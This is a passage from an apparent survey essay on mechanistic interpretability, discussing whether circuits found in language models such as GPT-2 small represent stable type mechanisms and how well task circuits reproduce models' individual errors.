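Makou and colleagues concluded that different circuits can belong to one mechanism, while Franco and colleagues found different mechanisms behind a shared component. The two groups varied different things, so their results need not conflict, though they seem to. Replacing a common word with a rare one does not change what the model has to do in the copying task, but changing the order of the names affects IOI because a cue such as "second item in a pair" identifies the right person in only one of the orders.

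They also compared circuits at different levels of detail. If Makou and colleagues transferred a circuit from ABBA to BABA sentences, they would keep the edges into head 9 and let those edges carry whatever signals the new sentence produced. The circuit might work perfectly on both kinds of sentence, and the test would not detect a change in the signals. High transfer would show only that the same connections were sufficient in both cases.

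A large Jaccard distance between two ACC++ circuits does not prove that the model computes the answer differently. Franco and colleagues did not test whether the signals from one cluster could replace those from the other. They did find that removing some of the signals ACC++ had selected often affected the model's performance. But if GPT-2 small has several redundant ways of marking a name, some of the differences between clusters might not reflect a difference in computation.

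The researchers could settle much of this by removing the "second item" signal from both kinds of sentence. If the signal is specific to the BABA mechanism, GPT-2 small should do worse on BABA sentences and be largely unaffected on the others. They could also try a sentence in which the names do not form a pair, such as "Jack went to the garden, where he met Kelly. Jack gave a basketball to". The model might still answer "Kelly", but head 9 should have to rely on a different signal.

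### Circuits as statistical estimates

The variation between Makou and colleagues' repetitions is an example of a more general problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit for a task as an estimate based on a sample. Researchers calculate how important each component is on individual prompts, combine the scores, and apply a selection rule such as a minimum score. The resulting circuit C depends on all of these steps:

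C = 𝒜({Ŝ(e)}, Λ)

where Ŝ(e) is the estimated importance of component e across the prompts, 𝒜 is the selection rule and Λ stands for its settings. A different sample of prompts or a different setting can give a different circuit even though the model is the same. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers seldom report how uncertain their circuits are.

Combining the scores can also hide a difference between prompts. Suppose one component has an importance of 1 on ABBA sentences and 0 on BABA sentences, while another has an importance of 0.5 on both. If the sample contains equal numbers of each sentence type, both components average 0.5. A rule that keeps everything above 0.4 then includes both in the circuit, without showing that the first matters only on ABBA sentences. If only 30% of the sample is ABBA sentences, the first component's average falls to 0.3 and the rule removes it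 from the circuit.

A larger sample would reduce the uncertainty, but there might still be more than one right answer. Makou and colleagues describe another paper, in which Méloux and others trained very small networks on logical functions and listed every explanation that met the field's usual criteria. For a single network, they found several circuits that reproduced its behaviour without error, and some circuits had several valid interpretations. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network. The same could be true of large models, where nobody can list all the candidates. Makou and colleagues found signs of it in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They add that their results do not show whether the models themselves contain several independent pathways, or whether there are just many ways to extract a working circuit from one network.

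Makou and colleagues therefore recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most of the runs. They also found that the usual way of testing a circuit can hide the problem, because it keeps all the outgoing edges of every component in the circuit, including edges that the search deleted. When they tested the edges common to all conditions this way, accuracy was between 51% and 99%, depending on the model, compared with between 12% and 62% when they kept only the selected edges.

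### Looking for a common core

If circuits vary around a stable centre, tracing many prompts may reveal it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, did this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept, such as toxicity, from a model's activations. For each of four concepts, they traced 100 prompts and built attribution graphs that explain the probe's score instead of the model's output. The graphs differed from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared in them 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Palit and colleagues conclude that many different circuits converge on a core.

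This is weaker evidence than the shared core in Makou and colleagues' circuits. A random feature from a large transcoder is inactive on most prompts, so a feature can appear many times more often than a random one and still be absent from many graphs. The most important toxicity feature, for example, was present on about half of the prompts. Makou and colleagues also showed that their core could do the task almost by itself, whereas these figures only measure how often features recur.

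Features can recur because the prompts share something other than the concept being studied. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it responded almost equally to positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to detect that the text is a review. Another feature appeared in 71 graphs for reasoning questions and in none for simple factual ones. It responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it probably reflects how the reasoning questions were phrased. To separate the concept from the format, a researcher would need prompts that express the same concept in different formats.

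Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, offer a tool that does something like this for facts. Their main method makes a small edit to a model's weights, for instance so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and identifies the features whose role in the attribution graph changes. To avoid relying on one sentence, the tool can repeat the comparison over several phrasings of the same fact. Since words move around when the phrasing changes, it adds up each feature's scores over all positions. It discards features that become more active in some phrasings and less active in others, and combines the remaining scores with the formula

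MPD = ((1/m) Σ_p Φ(p)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where m is the number of phrasings and Φ(p) is the feature's score on phrasing p. The value of ρ determines what kind of feature ranks highly. Suppose that one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. With ρ = ½, which favours breadth, the first feature gets 1 and the second 0.25. With ρ = 2, which favours peaks, the first still gets 1 but the second gets 2. For a claim about a type mechanism, the breadth score is the more relevant one. Friedman and Song have released this part of the tool but have not yet evaluated it.

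In Friedman and Song's results for the main method, one feature that promotes French words was important in four of 25 edits. All four involved facts about France, so the feature probably reflects shared knowledge. Another feature was important in 12 unrelated edits and had no recognizable meaning. It was active at the place in the network where the editing method writes its changes, and Friedman and Song suspect that it was tracking the edit itself. The most widely recurring part of a set of graphs may therefore come from the researchers' procedure.

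### Moving features between prompts

Taking features found on one prompt and using them on another is a stricter test of whether a mechanism recurs. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, first group features by their responses to a few related prompts. A feature that is active at "is" in "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" might detect the word "is" or promote whatever comes next. In one case, the feature was active at "is", "the" and "as" on other prompts, always just before "capital". They therefore labelled it as promoting "capital", which they could not have known from the first prompt alone.

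They then tested the groups by swapping one for another. For example, on a prompt about Fort Wayne, they suppressed the features for Indiana and its capital and amplified features from a graph about Minnesota. Gemma-2-2B's output changed from "Indianapolis" to "St", the start of "St. Paul". They tried this for all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states and repeated it in three other domains. As controls, they amplified and suppressed either random features from the same layers or the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of what those features represented.

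| Domain | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

Each percentage is the share of swaps that produced the intended answer. Birardi and Paulo let attention change during these swaps, which makes the successes more impressive than in tests that hold it fixed. The success rates are also a best case, because they tried several combinations of features and several strengths for each pair and counted the best result. They ran a search for the controls too, so the large gap for capitals and authors is hard to attribute to the search.

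The swaps show that features for Minnesota can have their usual effect in a context where the model would never have activated them. This supports the claim that Gemma-2-2B looks up state capitals with a general mechanism in which one state can be substituted for another. It doesn't show that the mechanism is identical for every state, since the combination of features that worked best depended on the target. The much lower rate for painters is difficult to interpret. The model may look up painters in a less uniform way, or the grouping, the graphs or the transcoder may have failed.

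### What makes two mechanisms the same

Whether two prompts involve one type mechanism or two depends on what counts as a difference. One could compare the circuits' structure (which components they use and how they connect), their function (what they do), or the signals that pass between components. These comparisons often lead to different answers for the same data.

| Comparison | Same structure? | Same function? | Same signals? |
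|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, two orders of names | Partly, with head 9 in both | Yes, both find the right name | Not at head 9 |
| mGPT, four languages | Largely | Yes | Partly |
| Pythia, common and rare words | No, judging by the circuits found | Yes, and the circuits mostly transfer | Not tested |
| Small models, two rules | No | No | Not tested |

The most common practice is to tell mechanisms apart by their structure. Krickel's example of insect eyes supports this, since people count compound eyes as a different mechanism because their parts are different. But researchers can only compare the circuits they find. Applied literally to these, the criterion would imply that the largest Pythia model has a different copying mechanism for each of three repetitions with equally common words. Applying it to the model's actual structure would make more sense, but if many circuits are equally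 valid, it is unclear which of them represents that structure.

Distinguishing mechanisms by function avoids this problem. But in a broad sense of function, every correct answer to an IOI prompt performs the same one, so there could be only one mechanism, and the term would add nothing to a description of the task. Makou and colleagues' transfer tests use a narrower sense. They check whether parts found under one condition can perform the task under another. In this sense, common and rare words share a copying mechanism, the two rules in the control do not, and it is still open whether the two orders of names do.

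Comparing circuits by their signals gives the finest distinctions. By this criterion, GPT-2 small has at least two mechanisms for IOI, Pythia-160M has more, and mGPT's mechanism differs somewhat from language to language. But no two prompts produce exactly the same signals, so it is hard to decide which differences should count as separate mechanisms. A clustering algorithm arranges the circuits in a tree, and the number of clusters depends on the height at which the researchers cut it. The height hardly matters in GPT-2 small because the split between name orders is so clear, but a higher cut would merge some of the groups in Pythia-160M.

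On Glennan's view of kinds, two circuits belong to one kind to the extent that the same model can represent both, so none of these criteria has to be the right one. A model that says only that head 9 copies the name fits both orders, and one that includes the "second item" signal fits only BABA. The choice of model still affects predictions, because only the detailed one gives a reason to expect trouble when the names stop forming a pair.

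This suggests using Glennan's change-relating generalizations to decide which differences matter. If two circuits respond in the same way to the same interventions, we can treat them as one mechanism even if they share few edges. Most of the differences between Makou and colleagues' circuits don't affect how the circuits respond, at least for the interventions they tried. But if removing a signal disrupts only one of two circuits, then they differ in a way that affects what the model will do on new prompts, even when both consist of the same heads. For the two orders of names, researchers have compared the circuits' signals but not yet their responses to interventions.

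## Whether a task circuit explains individual outputs

Researchers can also start with a circuit for a whole task and ask whether it explains the model's output on one prompt. In 2022, Wang and colleagues published a much-studied circuit for the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which GPT-2 small has to name the person mentioned only once. On average, the circuit performs the task nearly as well as the model. But on prompts where the wrong name scores higher in the model, the right name usually scores higher in the circuit.

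### The published IOI circuit

The circuit consists of 26 attention heads in seven groups. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", duplicate token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Previous token heads and induction heads together detect the repetition in another way. Negative name movers lower the scores of the names they attend to, and backup name movers copy the answer if the ordinary name movers stop working.

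Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence, but replaced one head's output along one path with its output when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the model's preference for the right name dropped, the path mattered. This led them to the name movers, then to the heads that influence where the name movers attend, and so on. They averaged each effect over many sentences, so they could easily have missed a head that mattered in only a few.

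To test the circuit, they used mean ablation, which fixes the output of every head outside the circuit at its average over sentences with three different names. The MLP blocks kept running as usual. They then calculated

F = average of (logit of the right name − logit of the repeated name)

for the model and for the circuit. F was 3.56 for the model, and the circuit's value differed by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. It did worse on a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model. For some sets of heads, the two values of F then differed by as much as 3.09. The model evidently had other ways of doing the task that the circuit left out.

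### How rare errors disappear from an average

In the 100,000 sentences that Zhang and colleagues used as a test set, GPT-2 small preferred the repeated name in 884. A made-up example with a similar error rate shows why F says little about such cases. Suppose that the model is right on 991 of 1,000 sentences, with a logit difference of 3.6 on each, and wrong on nine, with a difference of −0.5. A circuit gives 3.5 on the first 991 sentences and +0.5 on the other nine. The averages are

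model: (991 × 3.6 − 9 × 0.5) / 1,000 ≈ 3.563

circuit: (991 × 3.5 + 9 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 3.473

The circuit achieves 97.5% of the model's performance and chooses the same name on 99.1% of the sentences, but it reproduces none of the model's nine errors. If it did reproduce them, giving −0.5 on those sentences as the model does, it would score slightly worse on this measure, because its average would fall to 3.464, or 97.2% of the model's.

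Zhang and colleagues therefore report two numbers. Correct agreement is how often the circuit makes the same choice as the model on prompts the model gets right. Error agreement is how often the circuit makes the same wrong choice as the model on prompts the model gets wrong. In the example, these are 100% and 0%. For IOI they compare only the two names, so an error means that the repeated name scores higher than the correct one, even if neither is the most likely next text token.

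Under mean ablation, the published circuit and three circuits found by automatic methods reproduced between 97.3% and 99.5% of the model's correct answers, but only between 11.4% and 41.7% of its errors. Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce about half of the errors. The automatic methods selected circuits for matching the model's output probabilities, not for giving correct answers, so a preference for correct answers in the search doesn't explain the result.

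A less troubling explanation is that errors tend to be close calls, where a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the choice. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired errors with correct sentences on which the model's preference was about equally strong. They found a match for 805 of the 884 errors.

| IOI circuit, mean ablation | Errors reproduced, all | Errors reproduced, paired | Correct choices reproduced, paired |
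|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 15.2% | 14.8% | 94.9% |
| ACDC | 11.8% | 11.3% | 91.1% |
| EAP-IG | 41.7% | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| Edge Pruning | 11.4% | 11.1% | 93.0% |

Close calls account for some of the gap, especially for EAP-IG, but most of it remains.

The gap is smaller in other settings, sometimes because the circuit reproduces fewer of the model's correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the missing heads' outputs with values from a single three-name sentence instead of an average, the published circuit reproduced 40.6% of errors, but its agreement with the model's correct answers fell to 91.2%. On a task of completing the documentation of Python functions, the same change narrowed one circuit's gap from 41.3 points to 8.2, mainly because the circuit matched far fewer of the model's correct answers. Under mean ablation, another circuit for that task reproduced 69.4%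 of errors and 65.6% of correct choices.

On a set of multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges of Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 80.0% of the model's correct choices and 54.9% of its errors. Among correct choices made by margins as narrow as those of the errors, it reproduced only 46.7%, a lower share than for the errors. Task circuits can capture errors, but high average faithfulness does not show that they do.

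The rarity of errors only partly explains why circuits reproduce them less often than correct answers. Gemma-2 2B answered 38% of the science questions used to find its circuit incorrectly, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices and only 54.4% of its errors. In an ACDC search on IOI, giving errors half the total weight raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered its agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

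Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that very poor scores on individual prompts are mostly harmless. The usual faithfulness score divides the circuit's inaccuracy by how much the model's output changes between the prompt and a corrupted version of it. If that change is close to zero, even a small inaccuracy gives a very poor score. This is a good reason to distrust faithfulness scores for single prompts, but it doesn't affect Zhang and colleagues' results, because comparing choices doesn't involve this division.

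### The bone that went to Courtney

Zhang and colleagues then searched for attention heads that, when restored to the published circuit at particular positions, would make it repeat the model's errors without spoiling its correct answers. The search selected 63 additions. On 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong, these additions raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit repeated from 14.2% to 75.1%. They lowered the share of correct answers it repeated by 0.41 percentage points, from 99.34% to 98.93%. (On a further sample of 5,200 sentences, the drop was 0.85 points.) The larger circuit matched the model on 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers, a net gain of 31 sentences in 26,000, which would barely change a measure of overall agreement.

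Adding heads at random in a similar pattern reproduced between 17% and 41% of errors. Shifting the published circuit's output towards the repeated name, by enough to lose the same number of correct choices, reproduced 20.4%. The selected heads therefore carry information about which sentences the model gets wrong, and do more than make the circuit less accurate.

One of the errors is on the sentence "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is Sara, but GPT-2 small gives Courtney a higher probability. In the larger circuit, restored heads pass information about "bone" to the S-inhibition heads and change how they read the second "Courtney". Their changed output makes the name movers attend more to "Courtney" and copy it. S-inhibition heads generally keep the model from repeating the subject, but here the change in their output led the model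 to repeat it, so their usual effect is a poor guide to their effect in this case, as with Sober's squirrel.

To see how common this route was, Zhang and colleagues transferred the changed S-inhibition signal into the published circuit for each of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The circuit then gave the wrong name in 120 cases. In another test, they left the sentence unchanged but replaced the information the added heads received from the object with information from "snack". This restored the right name in 107 cases. When they also held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much, but not all, of the object's influence therefore passes through these heads.

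In another sentence, the model prefers Vanessa to Katie for a different reason. Five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the right name, which makes the name movers less likely to retrieve it. This change was enough to produce the wrong answer in 35 of the 137 cases. Since 120 and 35 add up to 18 more than 137, either change alone would have been enough in at least 18 sentences, as with the soldiers in Glennan's firing squad.

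### Objects that should not matter

Earlier work had already found that objects such as a bone and a snack are not interchangeable, even though the rule for IOI doesn't involve the object. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured how far the published circuit's output probabilities were from the model's on a million combinations of an IOI sentence and a second sentence that supplied the replacement values. The divergence averaged 5.15 but reached 14.64, and the worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when romantic objects appear. The circuit is therefore a worse account of GPT-2 small's choice of name when the object is a kiss, though the model may still choose correctly, because the measure doesn't distinguish errors from correct answers.

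Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found an even stronger effect of the object. On 300 IOI prompts, GPT-2 small failed 42 of the 45 in which someone gave "the keys", but only 19 of the other 255. They let the model write freely and counted anything except the right name as a failure, so their error rate of about 20% is not comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 0.9%. A feature for cryptographic keys was strongly active on the failed prompts and seemed to be the obvious cause, but removing it did not improve accuracy on the keys prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. In four of five repetitions with different prompts, a different feature was the best predictor of failure.

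### Sentences in a new format

Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict errors. Because the model relies on detecting the repeated name, they reasoned that repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt, GPT-2 small wrongly ranked John above Mary 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary IOI sentences. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%.

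Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that the circuit did better than the model, although one would expect it to have the same difficulty. With both names repeated, the average logit difference was 2.12 for the model and 2.72 for the circuit. When "Mary" occurred three times, it was 1.23 for the model and 3.17 for the circuit.

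The circuit succeeded because of the way researchers test it. Mean ablation had removed the paths from the second "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition but kept the paths from the second "John", because only those had mattered on the original sentences. The circuit therefore always suppressed John, which was correct. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits, they found the same 26 heads, with ten extra edges when "Mary" appeared twice and twenty when it appeared three times. These circuits achieved about 77% of the model's average performance. In this case the heads and their roles stayed the same in the new format, but the published list of connections did not show the competition between names that made the model less accurate.

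Results on other tasks are mixed. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) compared circuits for 136 pairs of variants of the same task. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit. In 86 pairs this was true in only one direction, and in seven it was true in neither. They also showed that one circuit can merge several mechanisms. They found a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, where 1 is perfect, but a circuit found from addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions. A faithful circuit may therefore contain a mechanism that did nothing on the prompt in question. Rai and colleagues add that averaging may only partly recover a mechanism that few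 examples use, which is presumably what happened to the mechanisms behind IOI errors.

Wu and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from such differences. They argue that researchers may never find a comprehensive circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in countless ways.

### Circuits for a single query

If a task circuit can miss what happened on one prompt, an obvious alternative is to look for a circuit for that prompt. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, do this in the original model, without transcoders. They score every edge by its estimated effect on one query, keep the edges with the highest scores, and check whether the resulting circuit behaves like the model. The check compares the query q with a corrupted version q′:

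NDF = 1 − min( |L(model, q) − L(circuit, q)| / |L(model, q) − L(model, q′)|, 1 )

Here L is a measure of the output, such as the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF) is 1 if the circuit matches the model exactly and 0 if it is off by at least as much as the corruption changes the model's output. In one of the paper's examples, L was −0.04 for the model on the original query, −0.16 for the model on the corrupted query, and 0.10 for the circuit. NDF gives this circuit 0, while an older score gave it more than 2, although 1 was supposed to be perfect.

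Scoring edges on the query alone worked badly, which Wu and Barez attribute to noisy estimates and to interactions between edges. They therefore wrote nine paraphrases of each query, found a circuit from each of the ten wordings, and kept the one that performed best on the original query. On multiple-choice exam questions, a circuit with 5,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama 3.2 1B reached an average NDF of about 0.6. Circuits found from the query alone needed about 200,000 edges to do as well. Averaging the scores over the paraphrases did not help, possibly because it reduces the weight of edges that matter only to the original wording.

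Because the method uses paraphrases, it is unclear whether the result describes a token mechanism or a type that the paraphrases share. For IOI, the "paraphrases" were other sentences from the dataset, so the best circuit for a sentence about Amy and Laura could come from one about two other people, which seems to be evidence for a type. However, the other sentences only supply candidate circuits, and the method selects among these by their performance on the original query. When Wu and Barez added random noise to the original scores instead of using paraphrases, they also found small, faithful circuits, though these were not as good. By contrast, the best of ten circuits with randomly chosen edges stayed near 0.2 until it had more than 50,000 edges.

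The test therefore supports a singular claim, that these edges are enough to approximate the model's output on this query. Showing that they form a type mechanism would require testing the winning circuit on the paraphrases as well. There is some structural evidence for a shared mechanism. For one IOI query, Wu and Barez compared the task circuit with circuits found from the query and five other sentences, each with a budget of 500 edges, and 66 edges appeared in all seven. These shared edges could be the core of a type mechanism, but they make up only about 13% of each circuit.

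Query circuits should be useful for studying errors, since the method applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. But on the exam questions, L compares the right option with the average of the wrong ones. If the right answer is A and the model chooses C, a circuit that chooses B could have the same L and a perfect score. Requiring the circuit to give the same wrong answer as the model, as Zhang and colleagues do, would rule this out.

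### Whether failures need singular explanations

The published circuit can't explain why GPT-2 small ranked Courtney above Sara, because the circuit ranks Sara higher and leaves out the influence of the bone. Cases like this favour explaining each failure individually.

A defender of type mechanisms can reply that the published circuit was incomplete. The researchers found the 63 additions by measuring average effects over hundreds of errors, not by tracing errors one at a time, and the original circuit came from the same kind of method. The additions reproduced most of the errors on new sentences, and a single pathway was enough to produce 120 of the 137 errors that Zhang and colleagues studied. The failures with "the keys" also form a type, though nobody has explained them. On this view, a full account of how GPT-2 small handles IOI sentences would cover its mistakes too, so they would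 need no separate singular explanation.

The evidence goes against the claim that failures in general fall outside all types, and a repair needs to cover the failure's type. But the larger circuit still misses 56 of the 225 errors. Researchers could keep adding heads until it reproduced every error, but at the extreme the circuit would be the whole network, which does not explain any of them.

Even a complete type mechanism would leave open which route produced a given error, because it would contain several routes to the same wrong name. Object information is often the cause, but replacing it did not restore the right name in 30 of the 137 cases, so it would be a mistake to assume it caused any one error. Only interventions on the particular run can show which route mattered there, and in at least 18 cases either of two routes would have been enough to produce the wrong name.
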